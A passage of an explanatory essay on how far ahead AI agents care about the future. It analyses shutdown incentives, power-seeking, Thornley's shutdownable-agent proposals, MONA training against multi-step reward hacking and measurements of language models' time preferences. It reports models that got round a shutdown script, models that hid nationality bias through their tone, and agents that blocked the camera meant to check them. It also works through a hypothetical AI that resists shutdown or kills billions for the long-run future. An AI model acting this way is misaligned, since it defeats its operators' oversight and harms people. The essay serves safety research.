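The horizon in the last row grows as the agent ages. Each weight 1/(k(k+1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), so neighbouring terms cancel in the sum, and the total weight from year t onwards is 1/t. The total from year 2t onwards is 1/(2t), so at age t half of the remaining weight lies from year 2t onwards. The agent therefore looks about as far ahead as it has already lived, which is about 100 years at age 100 and about 1,000 years at age 1,000.

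The weakness of this schedule is that it makes a new agent very impatient, because year 1 gets half of all the weight. The agent's designers can avoid this by numbering its first year 1,000 instead of 1. The agent then starts with a horizon of 1,000 years, and its weights are still consistent.

Slowly falling weights give a finite total only if growth in value is also limited. If the value of year k grows in proportion to k, the weighted values are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their sum grows without limit. In Goetz's model the value grows roughly as k² at first, so each early year adds about 120 to the total. The total is finite only because the galaxy eventually runs out of stars.

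The next table applies four of these schedules to Goetz's galaxy and gives the share of the value in each period. The shares for equal weights are based on the assumption that the stars last a billion years.

| Weights | First 100 years | Years 100 to 1,000 | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving every 10 years | 97% | 3% | 2 in 10^27 |
| Equal up to year 1,000, then 0 | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0 |
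| 1/(k(k+1)) | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98% |
| Equal for a billion years | 4 in 10^13 | 4 in 10^10 | Nearly all |

An agent's horizon alone doesn't determine which period dominates its plans. An agent with weights 1/(k(k+1)) gives half of its weight to the first year, but it expects so many more stars later that the first century contributes only 0.2 per cent of the total value. An agent with the cut-off expects half of the value to come after year 793, so it would concentrate on the last two centuries before it stops caring.

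An agent that weights all times equally still has a finite horizon if it expects a catastrophe to end everything eventually. *The discount rate is not zero*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats this risk as a reason for a positive discount rate and argues that preventing extinction gets too much weight compared with global health and poverty. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, half of the expected future lies within about 690 years, and if it is 1 per cent, within about 70. Unlike a pure time preference, this discount can change with the agent's actions. Halving a permanent yearly risk doubles the expected length of the future, so an agent with equal weights may have more reason to reduce the risk.

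### A cut-off after a thousand years

Yudkowsky also criticises the cut-off in his 2008 essay. He had met people who hoped to build artificial general intelligence, couldn't make their mathematics work for an endless future, and proposed a machine that would plan only a thousand years ahead. He objected that such a machine would not avoid an action that made the galaxy explode in year 1,001.

Suppose an action produces 1 extra unit of good this year and destroys everything from year 1,001 onwards. The machine takes the action, however good those later years would have been. An agent whose weights halve every ten years neglects them almost as much, since it refuses only if each later year would have been worth more than about 10^29 units. An agent that, in its first year, gives year k a weight of 1/(k(k+1)) refuses if each later year would have been worth more than about 500 units.

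One reply to Yudkowsky is that a cut-off may do less harm if the machine's goal is to give people the world they want. People in year 1,000 won't want to live in a galaxy that is about to explode, so the machine has to prevent that. Their concern for their own future leads the machine to plan past its cut-off.

This works only if the machine tries to actually satisfy people's wishes. If it only tries to make them feel satisfied, it can hide the explosives. When people in year 1,000 have a wish about year 1,050, the machine must also count that wish as important in year 1,000, even though the outcome comes after the cut-off. And people can't ask it to prevent a slow danger that none of them knows about.

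### The time-travel argument

In a conversation that prompted Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman suggested a further problem for exponential discounting. If the weight of a year keeps growing as we go further back, an AI with a 5 per cent discount rate has an almost unlimited incentive to look for a way to travel into the past. One of Goetz's commenters considered a far lower rate, at which weights halve every thousand years. Even then, sending one person back to the beginning of the universe for a year would be worth about 10^4,154,213 years of good life today, so almost any chance of success would justify devoting every resource to the attempt.

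An impatient agent can still have reason to pursue time travel, even if success is very unlikely. At a 5 per cent discount rate, a year's delay reduces the value of the agent's other plans by only about 5 per cent, which is trivial compared with what it could gain from time travel. Its impatience would be a reason to abandon the project only if it were certain that time travel is impossible, or if there were a limit on how much it could value anything.

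Goetz replied that an agent should discount for distance from the present in both directions, so that the distant past matters as little as the distant future. This removes the incentive but makes the agent inconsistent. Suppose its weights halve for every ten years before or after the present. In 2030 it gives 2040 twice the weight of 2050, but in 2060 it does the reverse. This is harmless as long as nobody can affect the past, but with a time machine, the agent in 2060 would want to undo the choices it made in 2030. A commenter suggested that weights that treat past and future alike are consistent only if they are all equal.

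Designers could also fix an agent's weights to calendar dates when they switch it on, and give every earlier date a weight of zero. The agent would have no reason to visit the beginning of the universe, but it could still want to return to the day it started. If the weights halved every ten years, that day would have about 1,000 times the weight of the present day after a century. That is a strong incentive, but far weaker than the one Shulman described.

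The underlying problem remains with equal weights. If an agent believes it would have an endless future if it escaped the end of the universe, it has an unlimited incentive to look for a way out, however unlikely it is to find one. In both cases the problem comes from multiplying a tiny probability by a value with no upper limit.

### When the future outweighs everyone alive

Goetz also saw dangers in caring about the future. He wrote that an AI that ignored the future might fail to settle other planets, but wouldn't kill 90 per cent of the people on Earth for threatening its plans during a dangerous period.

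Suppose that killing 7.2 billion of 8 billion people would lower the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, and that a trillion people will live about 500 years from now if humanity survives. An agent that weights all years equally, and has nothing else to restrain it, counts the lower risk as 10 billion lives saved and kills the 7.2 billion. If it instead gives each year 0.95 times the weight of the year before, those 10 billion lives count as less than a tenth of one life today, so it refuses.

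An agent with equal weights may still give distant effects little influence, because it can't predict them well. Suppose its actions affect any future year by an amount that varies around zero with variance v, and that the error in its forecast for t years ahead has variance s·t. If both follow a normal distribution, its best estimate of the effect is its forecast multiplied by

v / (v + s·t) = 1 / (1 + αt), where α = s/v.

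If α is 0.1, the agent should treat a forecast of 100 units in 90 years as only 10. The correction has the shape of hyperbolic discounting, but it depends on the agent's ignorance, so it shrinks as forecasts improve, while a discount built into the agent's goals would remain. The correction provides little protection in the case of extinction, because the agent can predict with confidence that if humanity dies out, no people will be alive in 500 years.

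Discounting may not protect the present either. If growth exceeded the discount rate forever, the far future would dominate again, and even a small probability of such growth would have this effect. One of Goetz's commenters says Bostrom has made this point about attempts to use discounting to avoid large sacrifices for future people.

Another participant in the thread proposed giving up a single utility function for everyone. He described three generations, X, Y and Z, and supposed that X could preserve something only Z will need. X doesn't care about Z, but Z's work will pay for Y's pensions, and Y has bargaining power over X. Y can therefore press X to preserve what Z needs, and X will act as if it cared about Z. Because the generations are bargaining, X never has to give up everything for Z. But the protection depends on an unbroken chain of generations that need one another, and nobody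 in the chain can bargain on behalf of people who would never exist if humanity died out.

The commenter who mentioned Bostrom wanted to limit concern for distant people by their number instead of their date. He didn't mind whether happy strangers in distant galaxies lived 5 years from now or a billion, but he didn't care about them "additively and unboundedly". For example, an agent might value N distant people as much as

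1 billion · N / (N + 1 billion)

people alive today. A trillion distant people then count as just under a billion, and lowering the risk of their never existing by 1 percentage point counts as about 10 million. The agent would refuse to kill 7.2 billion people for that. The same formula has a cost for the future, though. A second trillion people would add only about 500,000 to the total, so the agent would give them up to save a little more than half a million people today.

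## Decide how far ahead an AI system should care

An AI system that gives no weight to the far future may damage it, like the machine that would let the galaxy explode in year 1,001. But a system that cares about later centuries has a reason to keep running and gain resources, because both would help it shape those centuries. The people who can switch it off or change its goals could prevent this, so its time weights affect how it treats both them and future generations.

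### When control is worth its price

Suppose a system produces 10 units a day of whatever it values, and its operators will switch it off tonight. It can work as usual today, or spend the day trying to disable the switch, with a 10 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, it goes on producing 10 units a day for ever. If each day has g times the weight of the day before, working is worth 10, and attacking the switch is worth on average

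0.1 · 10 · (g + g·g + g·g·g + …) = g/(1−g).

If each day counts g times as much as the day before, all later days together count as much as today when g is 0.5, 9 times as much when g is 0.9 and 99 times as much when g is 0.99. By attacking the switch, the system loses 10 units today and gains an average of 1 unit on each later day, so it attacks if g is above about 0.909. If it weights days equally up to a cut-off, it attacks when more than ten later days count. The same thresholds apply to spending today on taking over a second computer, which would raise output from 10 to 11 units a day, because the loss and the average gain are the same.

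Discounting removes this incentive only if it is very steep. In the example, the weights have to halve about once a week. If they halve every ten years, later centuries count for almost nothing, but all the later days together still count as much as about 5,270 days at full weight. A 1 in 5,000 chance of disabling the switch would then justify giving up a day's work. If the system gave up nothing by disabling the switch, any concern for tomorrow would be enough to create the incentive.

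*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses Alexander Turner and colleagues' more general version of this argument. In one of their environments, an agent can enter a room on the left or right, or shut down for good. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward tend to avoid shutdown because it leaves them no further options. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents with a discount factor close to 1 will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

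Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar prove a related result in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). Their agent reaches a situation it never met in training. It can shut down and collect a reward once, or go to a state that it can revisit and collect a reward each time. Suppose shutdown gives a reward of 20, each visit gives 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Visiting at every step is worth 10, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the two rewards, shutdown is worth 1 and the visits are worth 200, so it stays on. The same swap turns any reward function that favours shutdown into one that favours staying on. The agent's time weights determine how much the repeated visits add. Visiting at every step multiplies the reward by 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, but by only 1.1 at 0.1.

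We can conclude that trained agents will probably avoid shutdown only if we also assume that they are equally likely to learn any reward function that fits their training. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) finds this implausible. An agent that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake, even if it has never seen one. He thinks an agent could learn to honour shutdown requests in the same way. Tarsney adds that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they bring unless we know its goals, though the ranking is more informative when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power.

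### Long tasks and long concerns

How far ahead a system cares is different from how long a task it can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably.

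These figures have grown about a hundredfold or more, but that doesn't show that the systems' effective horizons have grown too. A system could spend 16 hours writing a program and give no weight to anything after delivery, while a system that cares about the year 3026 could be unable to finish a five-minute job.

A system can also resist shutdown without caring about anything beyond its present task. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut this to 2 per cent for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that clearer instructions about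 how to comply eliminated the resistance in the three models they tested. The models may only have been trying to finish the list, so these results are poor evidence that they care about the long term.

### Train on one step at a time

One way to remove the incentive to pay now for control later is to train a myopic agent. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and learns to favour those that lead to reward. Ordinary training credits an action with the rewards that follow it as well as its own:

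r(1) + γ·r(2) + γ·γ·r(3) + …

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, credit each action only with

r(1) + a(1).

Here a(1) is approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with later steps, made without seeing what the action leads to. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval.

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through a series of actions that its designers wouldn't want. Suppose a system first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. Easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 for being correct. The program then earns 1 if the tests are easy and 0.6 if they are thorough. Ordinary training without discounting credits the easy tests with 2 and the thorough ones with 1.6, so the system learns to write easy tests. Under MONA both get 1, so a little approval for thoroughness is enough to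 make the system favour thorough tests.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a version of this experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. With ordinary training, the model learned to write simple tests and then poor programs that passed them. With MONA, it earned less reward, but its programs did better on tests it hadn't written. The comparison isolates the effect of myopia because both training methods used the same rewards at each step, and neither gave extra credit for covering more cases.

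In a second experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided each one from its own summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. After ordinary training, the model stopped naming nationalities but hinted at them through its tone, describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. When the researchers changed only the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about as well as a model can without using nationality, and changing the nationalities made little difference to its score.

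The third experiment used a simple grid on which an agent earned a reward for pushing a block into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a block go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead pushed one block in front of the camera to score twice. Fully myopic agents with accurate approval pushed in one block, as intended. When the approval was less accurate, agents needed to plan somewhat further ahead to do the task well, but over a range of planning horizons they still did so without blocking the camera.

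The protection disappears if approval depends on what the action leads to. When the researchers in the loan experiment based approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made from each summary, the system again learned to hint at nationality, because the hints changed the copy's decisions.

Myopic training also rules out some good plans. In a 2016 match, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose mistakes people could usually detect and correct. They intended it for systems whose plans people can't reliably judge.

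MONA doesn't stop a system from cheating within a single step, such as by writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. The system also has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action, though not to take actions now that would win higher approval for later ones. Training on single steps also doesn't guarantee that the agent will care only about single steps. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs, and a model might acquire longer-term aims that its training never rewarded.

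Designers can choose an intermediate horizon by crediting each action with the next few rewards. This usually makes the system more capable and also gives it more room to cheat over several steps. An agent that cared only about those rewards would not be time-consistent, because its horizon would move forward as time passed.

### Leave the long run to people

MONA moves some of the foresight from the system to an overseer. Designers can go further and leave all concern for the long run to the people or institutions that set the system's tasks. Suppose a foundation wants a sea wall to protect people in 3026. It asks one AI system to survey the wall this month, another to compare three repair plans, and a third to order the stone. After each task, the foundation decides what to do next. Its time weights determine how much 3026 matters, and the systems need not give that year any weight.

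An impatient foundation will neglect 3026 even if its systems work perfectly. The foundation must also understand enough to choose the tasks well. Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways for an overseer to judge a step. The most cautious is to approve it only if it would help the overseer finish the job himself. He can allow more plans if he judges how useful the step will be when the system carries on. He could also ask a research team or set up a prediction market, in which traders bet on the result. But with better predictions, he may reward cheating that he doesn't understand. In the loan experiment, traders might notice the hidden hints, predict a high score and so raise the approval, without explaining how the system would get that score.

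The foundation also needs a system that stops when asked. Thorstad compares such a system to his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. He thinks a request to shut down can change what an agent wants to do, partly because the request is evidence that something is wrong.

For example, suppose a system thinks its plan will do 10 units of good with probability 99.9 per cent and 1,000 units of harm otherwise. The plan is worth about 9 on average, so the system continues. Its operators would ask it to stop in 90 per cent of the harmful cases and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If they ask, the probability of harm rises to

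(0.001 · 0.9) / (0.001 · 0.9 + 0.999 · 0.01), or about 8 per cent.

The plan is now worth about −73, so the system prefers to stop. It would continue if it thought its operators were equally likely to stop a harmful plan and a harmless one, because their request would not be evidence of harm. It would also continue if it didn't care about the harm.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as an assistance game, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences and can defer to that person. Each act combines two choices, one about what to do and one about whether to shut down. One of the paper's conditions is that preferences about either choice shouldn't depend on preferences about the other.

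Thorstad questions whether shutdown is as hard a problem as some researchers think, since agents might defer to humans. He grants that this reply wouldn't work for agents that badly misunderstand human preferences or care little about them, but says that anyone who expects such agents must defend that assumption. A designer who wants protection even from badly trained systems needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on the systems caring about people.

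### Preferences only between histories of the same length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes giving agents an unusual time preference on purpose. It has two parts:

1. The agent has preferences between many pairs of histories of the same length.
2. It has no preference between any two histories of different lengths.

The length of a history here is the number of steps before the agent receives a shutdown signal. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers A to B if it always chooses A, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. An agent that makes paperclips might always choose 20 paperclips over 19 when both histories last two days. But it would choose at random between a one-day history with 10 paperclips and a two-day history with 20, or even a million. No utility function can represent these preferences, so they don't fit any set of time weights.

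Choosing at random whether to resist shutdown would be dangerous, but Thornley argues that capable agents won't do this. A capable agent is never completely sure when it will shut down, so each of its options has some probability of leading to every length. He extends the second part of the condition to options with uncertain results, and assumes that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. For example, a passenger who doesn't mind which seat she gets won't pay to improve her chance of a particular one. He proves from these conditions that the agent never gives anything up to make one length more likely than another, a property he calls neutrality.

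In the next example, resisting shutdown costs the agent 1 unit on the first day but makes a second day much more likely.

| Option | Total if it stops after day 1 | Total if it stops after day 2 | Chance of a second day | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 20 | 10% | 11 |
| Resist shutdown | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 |

An agent that maximises its average total resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the totals for each length separately, and it allows shutdown because that is better for both lengths. Resisting nearly always uses time or energy that the agent could have spent on its goal, so Thornley expects a neutral agent to allow shutdown in almost every situation.

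A neutral agent can still plan ahead. Thornley proves that, given some further assumptions about consistency, it will add up the expected utilities for the different lengths and choose the option with the highest sum, regardless of how likely each length is. In the example, allowing shutdown scores 10 + 20 = 30 and resisting scores 28. If the agent could instead spend the first day building a machine that produces 40 units on the second, it would do so, because that option scores 0 + 40 = 40.

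Designers can also give some lengths of time before shutdown more weight than others. The agent then behaves as if it believed that nothing it did could change its chances of being shut down at each point. It can therefore make long-term investments without wanting to protect itself from shutdown.

Thorstad objects that this design has a high "safety tax": it makes agents much less useful. He compares a neutral agent to someone who argues that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he would be better off not paying whether or not he is going to jail. The argument ignores that not paying could send him to jail. Similarly, a neutral agent ignores the chance to live longer and do more. In a grid game where pressing a button extends play from two steps to five, it chooses randomly between the two lengths, however many more coins it could collect in the longer game.

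If the short game yields 1 coin and the long one 100, an agent that gives both lengths an equal chance collects 50.5 coins on average instead of 100. The number of lost coins can grow without limit, but in this example the agent always gets at least half of the coins it could have had. It can lose a larger share when the lengths are uncertain. Suppose following the rules earns 10 units today and leaves a 99 per cent chance of running tomorrow, when the agent will earn 100. Breaking them earns 12 today but leaves only a 1 per cent chance of running tomorrow. Following the rules therefore earns 109 units on average, compared with 13 for breaking them. A neutral agent still breaks the rules, because this earns 2 more units whether it runs for one day or two.

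Thornley accepts that neutral agents can be reckless in this way. He replies that they will let people shut them down and retrain them, for instance to count rule-breaking as a loss. This works if the first day's damage is small enough to repair. A neutral agent can still avoid accidents such as being hit by a car, because Thornley doesn't count a broken robot as shut down if it hasn't received the shutdown signal.

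A neutral agent may also arrange in advance for its longer histories to be the good ones. Suppose a coin toss will decide whether the agent's second day is worth 20 units or 100. The agent's operators will always allow the 20-unit day but will prevent the 100-unit day four times out of five. The average value of a second day, given that it happens, is then about 33. Before the toss, the agent could build a device, without giving anything up, that raises the chance of keeping a 100-unit day to four in five. This would raise the average to about 56, so the agent would build the device even though it doesn't want a second day to be more likely. Thornley replies that building such a device usually requires giving something up, and that once the coin has landed the agent won't give anything up to resist shutdown.

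Thornley and colleagues report in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* that simple agents on grids can learn to be neutral between histories of different lengths while pursuing their goals effectively at each length. Their training method gives an agent less reward if it keeps choosing histories of the same length. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extend the method to language models in the post *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They offered four models chances to give something up in order to influence when shutdown occurred. The share of answers that did so was 5 to 20 percentage points lower than in models with conventional training, and 17 to 27 points lower when there was little to gain. The method therefore reduced resistance to shutdown, whereas Thornley's proof implies that there would be no resistance in such cases.

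### Matching the design to the task

The table suggests where to use each design and what would count as evidence that it had failed.

| Design | Suitable task | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic training with approval | Work with a measure of success that a system could game, but steps that a person can judge | Measured reward rises while results on independent checks get worse |
| Long-run concern left to people | Long projects that divide into tasks with clear ends | The system keeps working after a task ends, or slants its reports to influence the next one |
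| Same-length preferences | Long independent work that people must be able to stop | The system accepts a worse result to bring shutdown forward or put it off |

The first two designs work well together, since an institution can set the tasks and approve the steps within them. Neither suits work that moves too fast for people to follow. Same-length preferences might suit such work, but they are a poor choice for jobs where a sudden stop would be dangerous, such as controlling a dam, unless another system is ready to take over. An agent with these preferences won't give up anything to avoid being shut down at a bad moment unless its designers have made it care about what happens to the people downstream.

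A test for same-length preferences should include choices where the agent can delay shutdown by giving up very little, because an agent that refuses to give up a lot for a delay may still give up a little. It should also include choices that bring shutdown forward. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning any record of an agent's actions into a shutdown test, so researchers could look for failures in ordinary work as well as in special puzzles.

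### Regulating long-term planners

A capable system might pass such tests and behave differently afterwards. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, conclude that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents at all. They are most concerned about systems trained by reinforcement learning that plan over long periods far better than people do. If such a system aims to maximise its reward and people may withhold it, the system has a strong incentive to remove them from the process. Cohen and colleagues think other long-term planning agents have a similar incentive to deceive people and escape their control.

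The proposal also calls for mandatory reporting and production controls on the resources needed to build these agents. The argument for acting before anyone builds one is that such agents are hard to test both safely and reliably. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI), where Cohen works, asks how anyone could find out whether a system would bypass human control without giving it the opportunity to do so. A system may behave well in a sealed test because it recognises the test, but if it is tested in the open, a failure could itself be the disaster.

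Later work has questioned both the measure and the reasoning. *Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. A regulator can observe these sequences more easily than how far ahead a system cares, but they have the same limitation as METR's horizons. A rule based on them would cover a harmless system that spends a week translating a book, and could miss one that takes a few short actions toward a distant goal. Thorstad argues that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance to shutdown needs further assumptions and evidence, which would also weaken the case for a ban. Meanwhile, METR's measurements show that developers have kept building systems that can complete longer tasks.

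A rule that bans AI systems for their ability to plan far ahead would also ban Thornley's design, which is one of the proposed ways to make such systems safe. An agent with same-length preferences could plan decades ahead and still have almost no reason to resist shutdown. Regulators could exempt such an agent only if they could verify its preferences, so they would face the testing problem again.

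## Measure the time preference of a trained system

A regulator can start by studying a system's choices to learn how it weights different times, but agents with very different goals can make the same choices. In the comments on *Rationalists don't care about the future*, one commenter considers agents that discount later payments at the market rate of return. These agents may value early payoffs for their own sake, or they may care only about something they can buy in the distant future and want money early so they can invest it for longer. The commenter finds the second explanation slightly more realistic, but points out that both kinds of agent would make the same near-term investments.

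### Two agents that make the same choices

Suppose two agents can invest at 5 per cent a year. One, the spender, uses each payoff as soon as it arrives and divides its value by 1.05 for every year of delay. The other, the saver, cares only about how much it will have in 2126, and invests everything until then. If we offer them 100 now or a larger amount next year, both wait only if the larger amount is above 105. The spender does so because it discounts later payoffs, and the saver because 100 invested now would grow to 105. They agree about every pair of payments before 2126, so more questions of this kind won't tell us which agent is which.

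The saver discounts only because early money can grow, so a test should change how fast money grows or make offers close to the date the saver cares about.

| Choice | Spender | Saver |
|---|---|---|
| Investments return 2 per cent: 100 now or 103 next year | 100 now | 103 next year |
| Payoffs keep but can't grow: 100 now or 101 next year | 100 now | 101 next year |
| 100 that must be used now, or 1 in 2126 | 100 now | 1 in 2126 |
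| In 2126: 100 at once or 200 in 2127 | 200 in 2127 | 100 at once |

The agents must not be able to borrow during these tests. If the spender could borrow at 2 per cent against next year's 103, it could have about 101 now, so it would also choose the 103 despite being just as impatient.

Some agents give mixed results. The participant imagines that savers forecast the market return and build new agents with matching time weights. The new agents don't know about 2126, but a fixed instinct will make them exchange everything they own for the savers' favourite good that year. If the return falls to 2 per cent, they still take the 100, like the spender, but in 2126 they behave like the saver. The participant asks which description is really true of them but doesn't answer. To predict what they will do, we need to know both the weights and the instinct, and it makes little difference which we call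 their real preference.

### What the discount factor does in training

Developers who train a system by reinforcement learning give it habits that serve the developers' own aim. They choose the discount factor γ, which reduces the credit an action gets for later rewards. Suppose one action earns 1 immediately and another earns 2 after ten more steps. If γ is 0.9, the second action gets a credit of 2 · 0.9^10, or about 0.70, so the system learns to take the immediate reward. If γ is 0.99, the credit is about 1.81, so the system learns to wait.

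The discount factor therefore influences what the system learns, but it doesn't determine how the system will weight time afterwards, partly because it counts steps of training rather than days or years. If each step is one word of text, a factor of 0.99 halves the credit after about 69 words. A question about a payment in five years is about as long as one about a payment next month, so the factor doesn't determine how a language model answers either question.

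Training may also leave the system's time preference undetermined. Suppose that whenever the system could wait ten steps during training, waiting raised its reward from 1 to 3. The discounted value of waiting is then about 1.05 if the discount factor γ is 0.9 and about 2.71 if γ is 0.99. Both values exceed 1, so both factors teach the system to wait, and the two training runs could produce identical systems. Neither run shows what the system will do when waiting increases the reward by only half. Rewards also don't distinguish between outcomes after a training episode ends, because nothing after that point affects them.

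Some systems do keep using numbers that depend on the discount factor. In temporal-difference learning, a system learns to predict the discounted total of the rewards that will follow each situation, and it may use these predictions to choose actions. In situations like those in its training, it then acts as if it discounted at γ. But its choices still don't show what it values for its own sake. The participant in the 2011 discussion points out that an ideal agent would behave the same way whether it pursued the original rewards or the values that a perfectly trained system had learned to predict. For example, a chess program rewarded only for winning will learn to give a high value to being a rook ahead, and its moves don't show whether it wants the rook or only the win. Similarly, a system may take early payoffs because they led to later rewards in training, and keep taking them when they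 no longer do.

Language models have also learned from a huge amount of human writing about saving, debt and patience, so researchers have tried to measure the models' time preferences directly, mostly by asking them about money.

### Questions about money now or later

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a questionnaire that psychologists had designed for people. Each of its 27 questions offers a smaller amount today or a larger amount after a delay. The researchers assumed that a reward D days away has the weight

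1/(1 + kD),

and looked for the value of k that agreed with the most answers. A higher k means more impatience. The table shows their results and the weight that each k gives to a reward 100 days away.

| Who answered | k | Weight at 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, and models from Anthropic and Google | 0.0016 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0025 | 0.80 |
| People who did not use drugs | 0.013 | 0.43 |
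| People dependent on heroin | 0.025 | 0.29 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B are small language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. All the models had k values below 0.005, and a k of 0.005 gives a reward 100 days away about 0.67 of the weight of an immediate one. By this measure, every model was much more patient than the people. But even a k of 0.0016 is steep compared with ordinary interest rates, because someone with that k would want about $158 in a year instead of $100 today.

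A second method made Qwen3-4B look less patient than people, though it had looked more patient on the standard questions. The researchers kept the immediate amount and the delay fixed and changed the later amount until the model's answer flipped, which happened in 26 of the 27 questions. The average k was 0.076, which gives a reward 100 days away a weight of 0.12. A few extreme answers raised the average, but even the median, 0.018, was above the human value of 0.013.

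When Qwen3-4B explained its reasoning before answering, the researchers found a flipping point in only 10 questions. In one of the others, it took 31 dollars today over 620 dollars in a week, and the reason it gave was immediate access to the money. When the later amount was 85 dollars, it had also mentioned inflation, which could hardly matter over a week. In another case, it took 47 dollars today over 924 dollars in 160 days but chose to wait when the later amount was 925. An agent can have a threshold that sharp, but the model's explanations didn't describe one, and both times it gave reasons for taking the money today.

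For the results above, except the last example, the instructions told Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B to answer as a 35-year-old with a stable job and average finances. In the last example, Qwen3-4B answered as a heroin user in treatment. On the standard questions, that role multiplied k by about 1.6 in both models, close to the factor of about 2 between the two groups of people. But when Qwen3-8B explained its answers in this role, it often chose to wait, on the grounds that waiting would help its recovery. Once it chose 54 dollars in 117 days over 54 dollars today, as practice in controlling its impulses. Its answers seem to reflect advice about recovery more than how heroin users usually choose.

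Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found another odd pattern in Qwen3-4B. They varied the delay and the extra amount the model would get for waiting, and estimated how likely it was to wait. The longer the delay, the less extra money it needed. A negative time preference would have this effect, but a model with one should also accept slightly less money to receive it later. Qwen3-8B showed the usual pattern and required more for longer waits, though it discounted little over short ones. The difference may therefore come from the smaller model's difficulty with the questions.

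Tak and colleagues also found that models broke basic rules of rational choice, such as the ban on cyclic preferences, less often when they used a built-in mode that produces reasoning before the answer. But Qwen3-4B showed the odd pattern while using this mode, so a model can do better on general tests of consistency and still give strange answers about time.

### Choices with a deadline

Questions about patience have no correct answer, so it is hard to tell an unusual preference from a mistake. Rios-Sialer and colleagues therefore also gave models choices with a deadline. One investment paid 20,000 dollars in six months, and the other paid 100,000, 300,000 or 500,000 dollars in ten years. The prompt either gave no deadline or asked for the greatest benefit within a period of between one month and fifty years. They also varied the order of the options, their labels and how the situation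 was described, and gave each of 30 models 960 prompts.

If the deadline is one, two or five years away, only the six-month investment can pay in time. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a later version of Qwen3-4B, chose the ten-year investment in 47, 50 and 53 per cent of these cases, respectively. It mostly chose whichever investment came first. When the researchers swapped the order of the options, it chose the same investment both times in at most 6 per cent of the pairs.

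The leading models did much better. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and several Claude models chose the six-month investment in 95 to 100 per cent of these cases. Rios-Sialer and colleagues think the Claude models followed a rule of choosing the short-term option whenever the deadline was less than ten years away. This is plausible for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose answers depended on the order of the options at deadlines of twenty and fifty years. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which gave stable answers at those deadlines. Because the long-term investment always took ten years, the rule and correct reasoning lead to the same choices whenever at least one investment can pay in time. A better test would sometimes make the long-term investment pay after three years. With a five-year deadline, a model that understood the question would then choose the long-term investment,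 while a model using the rule would still choose the short-term one.

Without a deadline, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 chose the ten-year investment 96 per cent of the time, and the order of the options made little difference. Even the smallest long-term payment, 100,000 dollars, is equivalent to a return of about 18 per cent a year on the 20,000 dollars. Anyone who discounts at less than that would choose it, so the result doesn't show unusual patience. Averages can also hide an order effect. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the ten-year investment every time when the short-term option came first, but only 23 per cent of the time when the long-term option did, so its average of 62 per cent shouldn't be read as a mild preference for waiting.

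The researchers also studied the activations of Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Activations are the numbers a language model computes from text in order to generate what comes next. A simple classifier used them to identify whether an option was immediate or long-term with 99 per cent accuracy. When the researchers shifted the activations toward the long-term options, the relative odds of a long-term answer rose about 3.4-fold across 20 test prompts. A slightly stronger shift made the model's writing worse.

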